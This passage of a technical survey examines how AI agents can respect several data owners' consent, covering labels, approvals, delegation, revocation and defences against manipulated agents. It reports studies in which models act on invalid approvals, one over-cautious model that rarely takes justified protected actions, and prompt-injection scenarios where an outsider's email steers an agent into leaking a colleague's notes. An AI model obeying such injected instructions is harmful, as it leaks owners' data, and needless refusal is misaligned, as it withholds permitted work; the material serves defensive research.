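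{Ana: Ana, Dita, Eli; Chen: Chen, Ana, Dita, Eli}.

Eli is on both lists, so he may have it. Ben's veto now covers only what he contributed.

A model can often leave out one person's data and still produce a readable text. This is rarely possible with photos. Vishwamitra, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Towards PII-based multiparty access control for photo sharing in Online Social Networks*, criticize privacy settings that are too coarse to let people control only the part of a photo that concerns them. Such and Criado suggest blurring a person's face if no agreement is possible, but acknowledge that this can make the photo much less useful.

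The model has to start again with a clean context. If it were only told to remove Ben's price from the existing brief, his email, or a text derived from it, would still be in its context. The agent should also repeat its searches, because its earlier plan and search results may depend on the email. For example, if it found Chen's budget by searching for a product code that Ben had supplied, the choice of file would reveal something about the email.

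Chen may also need to review the new brief, because he agreed to one that compared his budget with Ben's price. Without the price, the model might state his actual budget instead.

Siddiqui and colleagues directly tested this approach with a tool-using assistant, though with trusted and untrusted sources instead of owners. When the omitted source was unnecessary, the rewritten answer matched the reference answer about as well as the original had. When the source was necessary, the match score fell by 0.34 with the smaller model and 0.31 with the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The brief's main conclusion depends on Ben's price, so Ana should expect Eli's version to be noticeably worse.

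### A separate version for each recipient

The agent can write one version for Dita from all three items and another for Eli from the permitted items, so Dita doesn't have to accept the weaker brief. Siddiqui and colleagues compare their own method with *secure multi-execution*, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level. Each run receives the real data for its own level and below, and dummy values for everything else. It would be safer for Ana's agent to omit Ben's price than to replace it with a dummy value, because Eli might take an invented figure seriously.

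The number of versions depends on how many sets of items the recipients are allowed to see, so twenty colleagues with the same permissions could receive the same version. But two versions may contain different conclusions, and Dita and Eli may discuss the purchase without realizing they read different documents. Eli should know that his version is incomplete, yet a note such as "supplier withheld consent" would disclose Ben's refusal. The company could instead put the same general notice on every brief it sends outside, whether or not anyone had refused.

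Fan and colleagues' tests of Harness-MU cover only part of this. Its separate calls for each user kept out other users' conversations, but not the data of an owner who had refused. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, finds that no benchmark yet runs an agent across its various data sources under one privacy policy. Such a benchmark could measure how much Eli's version loses and whether the two versions together reveal what Ben withheld.

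### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

Ana's company and Ben could agree on a rule before Ben quotes any price. Their contract might allow consultants to see quotes if they have signed a confidentiality agreement, or require Ben's approval each time but treat five working days of silence as consent. Either rule would help when an owner can't be reached. A fixed rule also reveals less than a case-by-case refusal, because Ben chooses it before there is a price that could influence his choice.

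The owners have to choose the rule together. Such and Criado criticize an earlier design that let the uploader pick a voting method for each item, because the uploader could use that choice to decide the outcome alone. If Ana could choose majority voting after hearing that Ben had refused, asking for his consent would be pointless. If Ben had accepted majority voting in advance and knew who could vote, he would have little reason to complain about losing. The owners can agree by consensus on a rule that requires less than consensus for individual decisions.

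Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal on a limited form of this, in which one owner lists the permitted recipients in advance, so their tests don't show how agents handle a rule negotiated by several owners. Farah also wouldn't be a party to any contract between Ben and Ana's company. The two firms can agree on how to treat each other's prices, but their agreement is a poor substitute for her permission to discuss her illness.

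## Who can authorize a release, and how is consent given?

When an action fails a policy check, agent systems commonly ask the user to approve it. In Ana's case, a dialog would show her the brief and Eli's address above an "approve" button. Clicking it would not give Ben's or Chen's consent, because the agent acts with Ana's authority, which can relax only her own policy.

Ana's approval still confirms that she wants this text to go to this person, which protects her if the agent misunderstood her request. *Agent libOS* treats human approval as one of several conditions. A process also needs permission for the operation and must stay within any limits on its task, and a person's approval can't replace either. Ana's approval could work the same way. The agent would need it to send the brief, but it wouldn't count toward Ben's or Chen's consent.

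Ana's approval would count as Ben's consent only if he, or someone who acts for him, had given her the power to consent for him. Ana might also type that Ben agreed by phone. She may well be right, and a company could accept her word for minor matters and hold her responsible for it. But the system would then be relying on Ana's report and shouldn't record it as Ben's approval.

### Three ways to consent

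Ben can agree in advance to a kind of disclosure, approve one exact message, or take part in a joint approval with other owners.

| Source of authority | What Ben agrees to | When the system must ask again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing delegation | A kind of disclosure, within stated limits | When a message falls outside the limits or the delegation expires | Ben may not foresee a particular message |
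| Approval of one message | An exact text for an exact recipient | Every time, even after a small edit | Frequent requests, which people may approve without reading |
| Joint approval | A release that other owners must also approve | Whenever a required approval is missing | One owner who never answers can block it |

These can be combined. Ben could rely on a standing delegation while Chen approves the exact message.

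*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines six kinds of delegation to agents. Full delegation lets the agent act for a person without limits. The other five restrict the agent to certain actions or files, attach conditions, cap how many times agents may pass the power on, set a time limit, or require several people to approve. Ben could combine some of these by letting Ana's agent show his quotes for this purchase until the end of the month, but only to consultants who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and without passing that power to another agent.

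One system stores delegations as links in a graph and evaluates the links at each request. For example, Bob, who may view a folder, delegates that access to an agent for one hour. The agent loses access when the hour ends or when its session leaves the relevant part of the organization.

That chain starts from someone who may view the folder, which works for reading but not for releasing. Ana may view Ben's email, so a similar chain would let her agent read it, but a chain for releasing the email has to start from Ben. Ibrahim and Li's framework could support this because it lets developers choose the starting point separately for each permission. However, a developer who reused the viewing rule for releases would let Ana authorize them without Ben's consent.

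### How APPA ties an approval to one message

*APPA* describes the approval of a single message in detail. The system keeps one running label for everything the agent has read, consisting of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. Suppose the agent has read all three of Ana's items, so the permitted readers are {Ana, Dita}, and the model proposes emailing the brief to Eli. APPA handles the proposal as follows:

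1. Code outside the model writes out the exact call, including the recipient and the text.
2. The code works out the label that would apply after the call. If L is the current label and d is the label expected for the tool's result, the new label is L ∧ d, which keeps only the readers that both allow and the lower of the two trust levels.
3. It compares the new label with the call's requirements. Eli isn't in {Ana, Dita}, so the call fails.
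4. It lists the routes that could clear the failure. One is a *ruling* from an authority, which can be a fixed rule, a human reviewer or another model.
5. Each authority examines the exact call. It can approve only what its *mandate*, written in advance, allows.
6. Once APPA has all the rulings it needs, it records them and sends the message in a single step. Nobody can use those rulings for another call.
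7. When the tool returns a result, APPA checks the result's actual label before the model sees it.

APPA checks the future label because some tools read and send data in one call. One of the paper's test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so a check of its current label would let the email go out.

In APPA, a ruling leaves the label unchanged. After the email to Eli, the brief's permitted readers are still {Ana, Dita}, so sending him a corrected version would need a new ruling. Under Myers and Liskov's rule, a release produces a copy with Eli on its reader lists, and the agent could send him that copy again without asking. Ben might prefer APPA's narrower permission, but Ana would probably find it tiresome to need another ruling if she noticed a typo just after he approved the release.

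APPA can require rulings from several authorities, but its label doesn't record which owner excluded Eli, so the people who configure the system must specify that the brief needs rulings from both Ben and Chen. If they gave Ana a mandate to approve any outside recipient, her ruling alone would be enough. They could also register a model as the authority for Ben's data, and the log would show a valid ruling that Ben knew nothing about. The paper proves that the agent's model can't forge a ruling or widen a mandate, but not that the right person holds the mandate.

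The agent's user gets no special access either. APPA treats the agent's replies to its user as a sink and checks them against the reader list, and a reply that fails this check can't serve as its own authorization. If Ana wasn't allowed to read one of Chen's files, she couldn't get its contents just by asking her agent.

### APPA's test results

The experiments covered 6,600 episodes, each a single attempt at a task, with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of these, 3,600 used the 24 tasks of an existing benchmark, AgentThreatBench, and 3,000 used Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks designed for the study. Half the episodes included a prompt that encouraged the model to take shortcuts and follow instructions embedded in the data. Code scored each episode by inspecting the resulting messages and files, so the scores didn't depend on another model's judgment.

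No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes with APPA's protections on. The agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. The table gives the number of completed tasks and successful attacks in 200 Bench-Corp episodes per model, with both prompts combined.

| System | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 176 completed, 0 attacks | 179 completed, 0 attacks | 180 completed, 0 attacks |
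| APPA with an open policy | 181 completed, 66 attacks | 180 completed, 71 attacks | 185 completed, 60 attacks |
| A policy built on FIDES | 77 completed, 64 attacks | 79 completed, 69 attacks | 87 completed, 57 attacks |

The protections only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks. The comparison with FIDES is less informative, because the APPA paper uses its own FIDES policies, which leave out rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as approval by an outside authority. On AgentThreatBench, DeepSeek completed more tasks under a FIDES policy than under APPA, but the FIDES policy let some attacks through.

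Another test with Luna prevented the agent from using the routes that APPA suggests after a failed check. The completion rate fell from 88% to 35%, and still no attacks succeeded. Blocking calls was therefore enough for security in these tests, but the agent needed permitted alternatives to the blocked calls to finish most of its work.

One Bench-Corp task closely resembles Ana's. A user asks for a merger brief for the chief financial officer and the controller that combines a personnel file with a finance file. Only the chief financial officer may read material from both, so the agent should withhold the controller's copy. Another task requires outside approval before the agent records a large payment.

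None of the 20 tasks involves owners who disagree about a release. The paper leaves approval fatigue to future work, so the results don't show whether a busy person in Ben's position would read a request before approving it. The 1,320 protected episodes repeat 44 task designs, so the absence of attacks is weaker evidence than it would be across 1,320 different designs. The guarantees also depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

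APPA's authors have a commercial interest in the results. The corresponding author uses an address at Archestra, an agent-security company that has raised $13.5 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Archestra lists two other authors, Matvey Kukuy and Ildar Iskhakov, as its chief executive and chief technology officer. The results may still be right, but tests by people with no stake in APPA would be more convincing.

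### A release that works once

Agent libOS ties an approval to more details. Its *exact release* covers one message to one destination and records the versions of the source files, their labels, the limits on the agent's task and a deadline. If Chen changed the budget after approving the brief, the file version would no longer match and the release would fail. The agent can't pass the release to another agent, and using it doesn't change any labels.

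Every recipient has to pass the check, so an approval for Eli wouldn't cover a colleague copied in on the same email. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the email went out, the system treats the release as used and doesn't retry automatically. Ana might then have to ask for approval again, but this is better than sending a confidential brief twice.

The design relies on a trusted human operator to grant these releases. The operator of Ana's agent would normally be Ana, so even an exact release wouldn't mean that the other owners had consented.

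### Which signatures are enough?

A system that collects several approvals needs to know which combinations are sufficient. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, list them as *qualified signer sets*. For an action x, the family 𝒬ₓ contains every set of people whose joint approval is enough. A group S can authorize x when

Q ⊆ S for some Q in 𝒬ₓ.

For sending the brief to Eli, the labels in the running example give

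𝒬 = {{Ben, Chen}}.

Ana isn't in the set because her policy already admits Eli. Her confirmation that she wants to send the email is a separate requirement. Other rules would produce other families:

| Rule | Who can authorize sending the brief to Eli |
|---|---|
| Every owner who excludes Eli must agree | Ben and Chen |
| Either correspondent may release the email | Ben and Chen, or Ana and Chen |
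| Chen's employer may act for him | Ben and Chen, or Ben and the company |
| Any two of the three owners may decide | Any two of Ana, Ben and Chen |

Zhu and colleagues also define the *authority cut*, the size of the smallest qualified set:

κ = min |Q| over all Q in 𝒬ₓ.

A system's designer can use the cut to see how many signers an attacker must compromise to get a valid approval for a false claim. The cut is two for every rule in the table, but the rules give Ben very different amounts of control. Under the last rule, Ana and Chen could release his price without him. Ben has a veto only if he belongs to every qualified set, so he should ask to see the sets themselves.

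Before allowing a protected action, the tool checks that the signed approvals are for this exact action, object and version, that they are recent enough, and that they include a complete qualified set. Two signatures from the same person count as one. The person or agent who delivers an approval doesn't need the authority to give one, so Ana's agent could deliver Ben's signed approval to the mail tool.

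The tool has to verify the signatures itself, because some models act on bad approvals. In simulated tasks with false claims and invalid approvals, Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 54.2% of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool carried out none of these requests. This follows from its design, as long as no action can bypass the check.

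A claim can have valid signatures and still be false. In another test, which used only Llama, the researchers supplied valid approvals from enough compromised signers, and the false claims got through every time. Ben's signature would show that he agreed to the release, but not that he had accurate information about Eli.

Requiring more signatures may also make an agent too cautious. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude took the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases that justified it. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a possible drawback of the rule, though their tasks were artificial and this part of the study covered only two models.

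Joint approval is secure only if each signer controls a separate credential. If Ana's company issued Ben's login for its approval page, an administrator there might be able to sign as him. Ben would be safer using a credential issued by his own firm.

Ibrahim and Li's group delegation requires approval from any n of m people. Their permission engine has no general way to count, so trusted code has to count the approvals before adding the delegation to the graph. The agent can then use the delegation for as long as its other conditions hold. Zhu and colleagues' tool instead checks the signatures for every protected action.

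An n-of-m rule suits people who share the same responsibility. For example, any two of three finance officers at Chen's company might be able to release the budget. The rule doesn't suit Ben and Chen, because each is protecting something different. Qualified signer sets can cover both cases by requiring Ben and any two of the finance officers.

### How can Ben approve a text he may not read?

Requiring people to approve an exact message causes a problem for joint outputs. Ben would have to see the brief before approving it, but he isn't one of its permitted readers. Even a short request can reveal too much. If Ana's agent asks Ben whether Eli may learn that Ben's offer fits comfortably within the budget, Ben learns that he could have charged more.

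The agent could show each owner only the parts that come from his own data, but the sentence comparing the two figures can't be divided this way. Dita is allowed to read the whole brief, so she could confirm that it reveals no more than Ben accepted. But then Ben would rely on his customer's manager to protect his price.

Ben could instead approve a question without learning the answer. *Decentralized Delimited Release* (Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2011) develops this idea for programs that use decentralized labels without acts-for relations. Each owner provides *escape hatches*, written (e, ℓ), where e is an expression and ℓ is the level at which observers may learn its value. A program may reveal only what every owner's policies and escape hatches allow.

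In one of their examples, one owner wants to keep x secret, and another wants to keep both x and y secret. The first agrees to reveal x, and the second agrees to reveal only the sum x + y. An outside observer may then learn the sum but neither number, because the sum is the only value that both owners allow to be revealed.

Let b be Ben's price and c Chen's ceiling. If both men provide the escape hatch

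(b ≤ c, Eli),

a short program can calculate the answer and send Eli a yes or no. Ben doesn't have to see Chen's ceiling or the answer. But suppose Chen had only agreed to reveal his ceiling rounded to the nearest 10,000. Two ceilings that round to the same figure can give different answers to b ≤ c, so his consent wouldn't cover the comparison.

The formal condition considers pairs of possible starting values. If at least one owner's policy, even with his escape hatches, forbids an observer from telling the two apart, the program's results must not let the observer do so.

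This prevents *laundering*. Suppose an agent has permission to reveal whether b ≤ c. It could replace c with 10,000, run the comparison, repeat with 20,000, and soon have a good estimate of Ben's price. The condition forbids this because the permission covers only the original values of b and c. Magazinius and colleagues point out that Jif doesn't distinguish between revealing whether a password matches and revealing the password.

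Their method works on ordinary programs. They built a monitor for a simple language and a prototype for a small subset of JavaScript, and the monitor blocks some programs that are safe. For Ana's brief, the comparison would have to run outside the language model. The model could put the yes or no into a sentence, but if its input included both figures, it might add a word like "comfortably", which would reveal more to Eli than the two owners approved.

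### When each owner's consent depends on the other's

Sometimes one owner agrees to share only if another does too. Magazinius and colleagues give the example of Gmail and Facebook swapping address books, where neither wants to share its own without getting the other's. Ben might agree to show Eli his price only if Chen tells Ben the ceiling.

The comparison b ≤ c satisfies this condition automatically because it needs both owners' consent. In a swap of two separate items, however, Ben alone controls his price, so once he approved its release, the system could send it to Eli before Chen had agreed. To prevent this, the owners would need a trusted program that holds both items until it has both approvals and then sends them together.

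APPA could support this if a single tool call delivered both items, since it collects all the rulings before the call goes ahead. But its single step covers only its own log and the moment of sending, so if the message to Ben bounced, APPA couldn't take his price back from Eli.

### Limits on what the recipient does next

Ben may want to restrict what happens to the information after Eli's side receives it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, attach a contract to each disclosure:

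c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ).

The contract states the purpose p, the recipient r, the permitted fields F, how long the disclosure remains valid (ℓ), where it may go next (φ) and whether an agent may save it to memory (μ). Anything derived from the disclosure can keep these limits or tighten them, but can't loosen them:

F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ.

Ben might let Eli's agent use the answer about the budget for advice on this purchase, for one week, without forwarding or saving it. In the paper, the application or its policy authority issues the contracts, so Ana's company would have to build Ben's terms into its system.

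MNC also reduces what the owner has to approve. The application prepares several possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare confirmation, and MNC picks the one with the lowest estimated risk that still lets the recipient do the task. The test covered 200 simulated multi-agent tasks, each run with three small open models. When agents shared information freely, access to their internal messages raised an attacker's accuracy at guessing private facts by 32.6 percentage points. With MNC, the increase was 3.5 points, and task success rose from 37.3% to 56.7%.

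Another test measured the effect of the contract separately from the choice of words. A system that only shortened the message allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding it, saving it or reading it after it expired. MNC allowed 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of authorized messages. A simpler monitor allowed 0.8%, so most of the benefit came from having any code that checked later uses.

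Ben might also approve several messages that are harmless individually but together let Eli work out his price. One version of MNC keeps a running estimate of what the messages reveal and stops when the total reaches a limit. It reduced the attacker's gain from 3.5 to 2.6 points, but task success fell from 56.7% to 47.3%.

The monitor can enforce these contracts only where it controls the next step. It could stop Eli's agent from forwarding the answer if the agent ran under the same monitor, but it couldn't stop Eli from telling a colleague what he had read. Once a person reads the answer, Ben has to rely on that person's promise to respect his limits, which he can strengthen with a confidentiality agreement.

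### When an owner withdraws consent

Suppose Ben authorizes Ana's agent to release his price, and the agent passes that power to a mailing agent that will send the brief on Friday. Chen has also agreed. On Thursday, Ben withdraws the power he gave Ana's agent. The mailing agent must now not send the brief unless it has another source of authority, such as a direct authorization from Ben. Wednesday's list of who could release the price would be the same with or without that direct authorization, so the list is not enough to determine whether the mailing agent may still send the brief.

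Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove that such a list isn't enough once people can revoke their grants. Even a complete record of who can reach whom through chains of delegation can leave at least

N(N − 1)/2

yes-or-no facts about the individual grants undetermined, where N is the number of people and agents other than the original owner. With 20 of them, that is 190 facts, any of which could decide a future case. For each kind of permission, the memory needed grows in proportion to N without revocation and to N² with it.

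An agent's summary of past approvals is therefore a poor record of consent. The researchers built pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. Given the full history, GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs. Given a short extract, it never answered both correctly, because the extracts for the two cases were identical.

Models also had trouble keeping their own records. Qwen3.6 solved 94 of 96 pairs when it received an exact ledger of grants, but only 57 when it relied on notes it had updated as events occurred. Some failures came from faulty notes, and in others the model answered wrongly even though its notes were adequate.

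A ledger outside the model can also stop mistakes from taking effect. In two sets of 128 episodes, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions. All eight went ahead when the ledger's decision was only advisory, and none did when code enforced it. Eight attempts is a small sample, but the enforced result depends on the ledger being correct, not on how well the model reasons.

Single-use approvals make revocation simpler. APPA and Agent libOS leave the original labels in place, so if Ben stops approving messages, the next one to Eli fails without any cleanup. If the agent had made a copy of the brief with Eli on Ben's reader list, the company would have to find every such copy and restore the old label. Neither approach can recall a brief that Eli has already read, though Ben can ask Eli to delete it, and a contract might require Eli to do so.

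## What stops a manipulated agent from using an owner's authority?

An owner's authority protects her only if the agent uses it as she intended. Suppose Ben sends Ana another email, asking for her notes on the purchase. The notes have the label {Ana: Ana, Dita, Eli}, so Ben may not read them. But Ana's agent runs with her authority, and Myers and Liskov's release rule therefore lets it add any reader to her policy. If the model treats Ben's request as an instruction, the agent can add him as a reader and send him the notes, and the label check will pass.

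The release rule depends on whose authority the program has, not on who influenced the decision to use it. Several lines of research try to fix this weakness.

### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

Zdancewic and Myers introduced *robust declassification* in 2001. It requires that an attacker cannot influence whether a program releases information or what information it releases. The second condition matters because Ben might be unable to trigger a release but able to change the contents of one that Ana has already approved.

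Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, define the property by comparing four runs of a system. Let s and s′ be two starting states with different secrets, let a and a′ be two attacks, and write s[a] for state s after attack a. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the condition is:

If s[a] and s′[a] look the same to the attacker, then s[a′] and s′[a′] must look the same too.

For example, s and s′ could contain different versions of Ana's notes. If Ben sends an ordinary price quote, he gets the same reply for both versions. He must therefore also get the same reply for both when he asks for the notes, so an agent that sends him the notes fails this test.

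Earlier definitions assumed a single attacker. In an office, who might attack depends on whose data is being protected, since Ben might try to get Ana's notes and Ana might try to pass on Ben's price. Chong and Myers therefore add *writer policies* to the decentralized label model. The policy {Ana ← Ben} means that, as far as Ana is concerned, only she, Ben or someone who acts for one of them could have influenced the data.

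Suppose a program wants to change a label from L_from to L_to, and let pc be the label of everything that influenced this decision. From each principal p's point of view, every reader q who would gain access must satisfy

q ∉ writers(p, pc) and q ∉ writers(p, L_from).

People who gain access to data must not have influenced the data or the decision to release it, including when to release it. In the paper's auction example, Alice's bid must stay secret until Bob has submitted his, so Bob must not be able to make the program open her bid early.

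If the model reads Ben's email before it proposes sending him Ana's notes, the check fails because Ben is among the writers of pc and would gain access to the notes. If Ana asks for the notes to go to Ben and the agent acts before opening his email, the check passes. The system has to count everything in the model's context as an influence, as it does for the brief's label.

This condition doesn't stop two people who work together. Suppose Ben's email asks the agent to send the notes to Gus, his colleague. Gus would gain access, but the check passes because only Ben wrote the email. One remedy is to create a group called Outsiders, declare that Ben and Gus each act for it, and record the group as the writer of all mail from outside the company. The check would then fail for Gus too. The drawback is that, after reading any outside email, the agent couldn't give anyone in the group new access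 to anything.

### When a program decides to trust Ben's text

Strict robustness also prevents some ordinary work. If Ben asks for one of two product specifications, his email has to influence which one the agent sends. Chong and Myers give a similar example, in which a customer pays a fee and picks one of two files to download. The seller is willing to release either file, but letting the customer's choice determine which one violates robustness.

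A program can solve this by *endorsing* the choice, which means deliberately treating it as trusted. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic extended robustness to programs with endorsement and showed how a compiler can check it. Their extended property, qualified robustness, lets an attacker influence a release only through values the program explicitly endorses. Its definition treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything, so the programmer should be willing to accept every possible value. Ana's agent could safely endorse a choice between two specifications she is willing to send, but endorsing the whole email would let Ben choose what to ask for.

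Endorsement can also help an attacker exploit a secret he has never seen. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the system lets him submit a bid computed from it, such as her bid plus one. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. According to the paper, every earlier information flow model that allowed such exceptions had this kind of weakness.

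Ben could try the same trick on Ana's agent. Suppose Chen has authorized it to confirm agreed prices to suppliers, and Ben writes, "Please set our price at 1% below your ceiling." The agent looks up the ceiling in Chen's budget and calculates the price. If the program endorses that figure as Ben's offer and confirms it to him, Ben can divide it by 0.99 to get the ceiling.

*Transparent endorsement* prevents this by letting a program endorse information only if the person who supplied it could have read it. The program could endorse a price that Ben typed himself, but it can't treat the calculated price as Ben's own offer, because that price depends on Chen's budget, which Ben isn't allowed to read.

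Ren and colleagues' release check is based on nonmalleable information flow, which combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading either. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) describes the same gap in an earlier language, which kept attackers from influencing the decision to release a secret but did not always keep them from influencing the secret itself. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that their small language enforces both conditions and expect the approach to carry over easily to decentralized labels.

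An endorsement can meet both conditions and still be unwise. Ben can read his own email, so transparent endorsement allows a program to endorse his request for Ana's notes. If her agent's software routinely endorsed such requests, she would lose the protection that robust declassification gives her.

### Endorsement in an agent's conversations

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, study endorsement in programs that call language models. Their LLMbda calculus, first described in February 2026, is a small programming language in which both every value and the conversation with the model have labels. A program can prompt the model, copy the conversation with "fork" or empty it with "clear", so it can give untrusted text to a model in a separate conversation without a special architecture like CaMeL's.

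In one example, an agent uses an email's category as the subject of its reply. A model reads the email in a separate conversation and picks one category from a fixed list. The category is untrusted because it depends on the email. The sending tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the program endorses the category. With n categories, the email's sender can control at most log₂ n bits of the reply. Eight categories allow three bits, which is too little to insert an instruction.

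An endorsement changes only the part of a label that records trust. If i is the trust level the program asks for and s is the value's existing confidentiality, the result has the label

pc ⊔ ⟨i, s⟩.

The value's secrecy therefore can't fall. Because the label also includes pc, an endorsement has no effect in an untrusted context. If Ben's email led the model to write code that endorsed his request, the code would run as untrusted, so the request would stay untrusted.

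Garby and colleagues prove two main theorems. The first is a version of noninterference for programs whose outputs vary at random. If two inputs differ only in data an observer may not see, the probabilities of what the observer sees can differ only because some runs don't finish. Write μ and ν for the two sets of probabilities, Δ for the distance between them and d for the chance that a run doesn't finish. Then

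Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2.

Runs stopped by a policy count as unfinished. If the policy stopped 10% of runs with one version of Chen's budget and none with another, the distance could be at most 0.05.

The second theorem shows that this protection for secrets holds under any use of endorsement, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The theorem doesn't assume the model resists manipulation. The researchers checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved that the interpreter running the agent matches the mathematical definition.

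Their payment tool shows how this would help Ana. It requires a trusted recipient who is also allowed to read the payment details. A similar email tool would block sending Ana's notes to Ben for two reasons. His email supplied the request and address, and he isn't one of the notes' readers. Endorsing the address would remove only the first reason. But Ana couldn't choose to send Ben her notes either, since that requires declassification. The theorem can allow declassification instead of endorsement, but then it protects trust and no longer secrecy. It doesn't provide the link between the two that robust declassification requires.

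One endorsement can also lead to others. If a program endorses Ben's email and then asks the model to write code based on it, that code runs as trusted and can endorse more data. Garby and colleagues propose a wrapper that marks each endorsed value and refuses to endorse a marked value again. They haven't yet formally defined what the wrapper guarantees. One difficulty is that two programs can produce the same result with the same label even though an attacker controls whether the endorsement happens in one program but not the other.

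### How much endorsement helped in tests

The researchers built an agent called Randori and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It writes and debugs its program using mock data, then writes a final version, including any endorsements, before it sees real data. The table shows how many of 48 attempts succeeded when there was no attack.

| Model | Randori | Randori without endorsement | CaMeL with policies |
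|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | not tested | 18 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 30 | not tested |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 26 | 18 |

Endorsement made some additional tasks possible, such as paying a bill described in an untrusted file. The comparison with CaMeL makes Randori look somewhat better than it should, because Randori's tool policies are less strict.

With endorsement allowed, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Ana would face the same risk if she told her agent to follow any instructions in Ben's email, because she would be letting the email's contents determine what the agent did. The low total also overstates how much the labels helped. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that the agent's plan would never contain, so planning before reading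 the data was normally enough to stop it.

The guarantee also covers only what the labels track. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed programs in an ordinary Python loop that its labels don't cover. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could leak the secret one bit at a time. Randori avoids this by running its retries inside the labeled language, but its developers must still label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

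### Checking everyone who influenced an action

In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) use labels that record which people influenced an action, whereas the simplest FIDES labels record only whether data is trusted. They argue that text alone can't show whether an instruction is authorized. Suppose an authorized manager and an attacker write identically worded documents requesting a payment. A fixed rule that considers only the text and the user's request must treat both documents the same way, so it either blocks the manager or lets the attacker through.

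Conflux uses the permissions an organization already has. For an agent's run e and a proposed action a, the *decision context* DC(e, a) contains the authors of everything the model has taken in, together with the recorded sources of sensitive details such as the recipient. P(u, a) means that principal u currently has permission to perform the action. The authorization rule permits it only if the decision context is known, is not empty, and satisfies

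P(u, a) for every u in DC(e, a).

When Ben asks for Ana's notes, the decision context is {Ana, Ben}. If Ben has no permission to send mail from Ana's account, the rule blocks the email without anyone having to identify his request as an attack. It also blocks an email sending the notes to Gus, because Ben's influence counts no matter who benefits.

Conflux's theorem doesn't cover this example. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat a message as a disclosure, which has its own checks, and apply the theorem only to other actions with outside effects, such as updating a customer record. A system for Ana would have to add a permission for sending messages and check it for everyone in the decision context. The examples below assume it does.

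Reading another person's data can only reduce what the agent is permitted to do, so the order of its work matters. Ana's agent could send her notes to Eli before opening Ben's email, or read the email in a separate branch. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this *exposure planning*. Exposure planning can't help when a single action needs both people's data.

The theorem establishes that no action covered by the rule goes ahead if anyone who influenced it lacks permission for it. It depends on five assumptions:

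1. Every such action passes through Conflux and goes ahead only if all the checks permit it.
2. The records identify everyone whose input influenced the model's proposal or the action, including anyone who influenced the choice of tool or recipient. A copied text keeps its original authors.
3. The software applies the authorization rule correctly.
4. The system repeats the check on the exact action just before carrying it out, and nobody can change the policy in between. APPA ties its rulings to exact calls for a similar reason.
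5. The decision context is known and contains at least one principal.

Besides authorization, Conflux separately checks whether a principal may read an input, whether the intended audience may see the action, and whether there is consent for the disclosure or effect. An action must pass every check. For example, Chen's consent to sharing his budget with Eli wouldn't authorize Ben to send mail.

### Where influence and ownership give different answers

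An owner policy limits who may receive data, while Conflux's authorization rule limits who may influence an action. Suppose the company lets Ana and Chen, but not Ben, send mail to Dita and Eli. The table compares the two checks for an agent with only Ana's authority.

| Message | Owner policies | Conflux's authorization rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brief from all three items, sent to Dita | Pass: every owner permits her | Fail: Ben influenced it |
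| Brief from Ana's notes and Chen's budget, sent to Eli | Fail: Chen excludes him | Pass: Ana and Chen may both email him |
| Ana's notes, sent to Ben because his email asked for them | Pass: the agent can use Ana's authority | Fail: Ben influenced it |
| Ana's notes, sent to Eli at her request | Pass | Pass |

A system needs both owner policies and the authorization rule, because with only the policies Ben could trick the agent into giving him Ana's notes, and with only the rule Ana could send Chen's budget information to Eli. Conflux's visibility and consent checks could enforce Chen's restriction, but someone would first have to add his policy to them.

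The authorization rule can block messages that every owner allows. For example, it blocks the brief for Dita because the agent learned the price from Ben, even though all three owners let her read it. Robust declassification would allow the brief, because Dita could already read all three items and nobody would gain access. The company could add a permission that lets suppliers influence internal reports. Its existing access controls probably don't include one, because administrators usually write them for people who send mail, not for people whose words appear in it.

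### What could go wrong with the records

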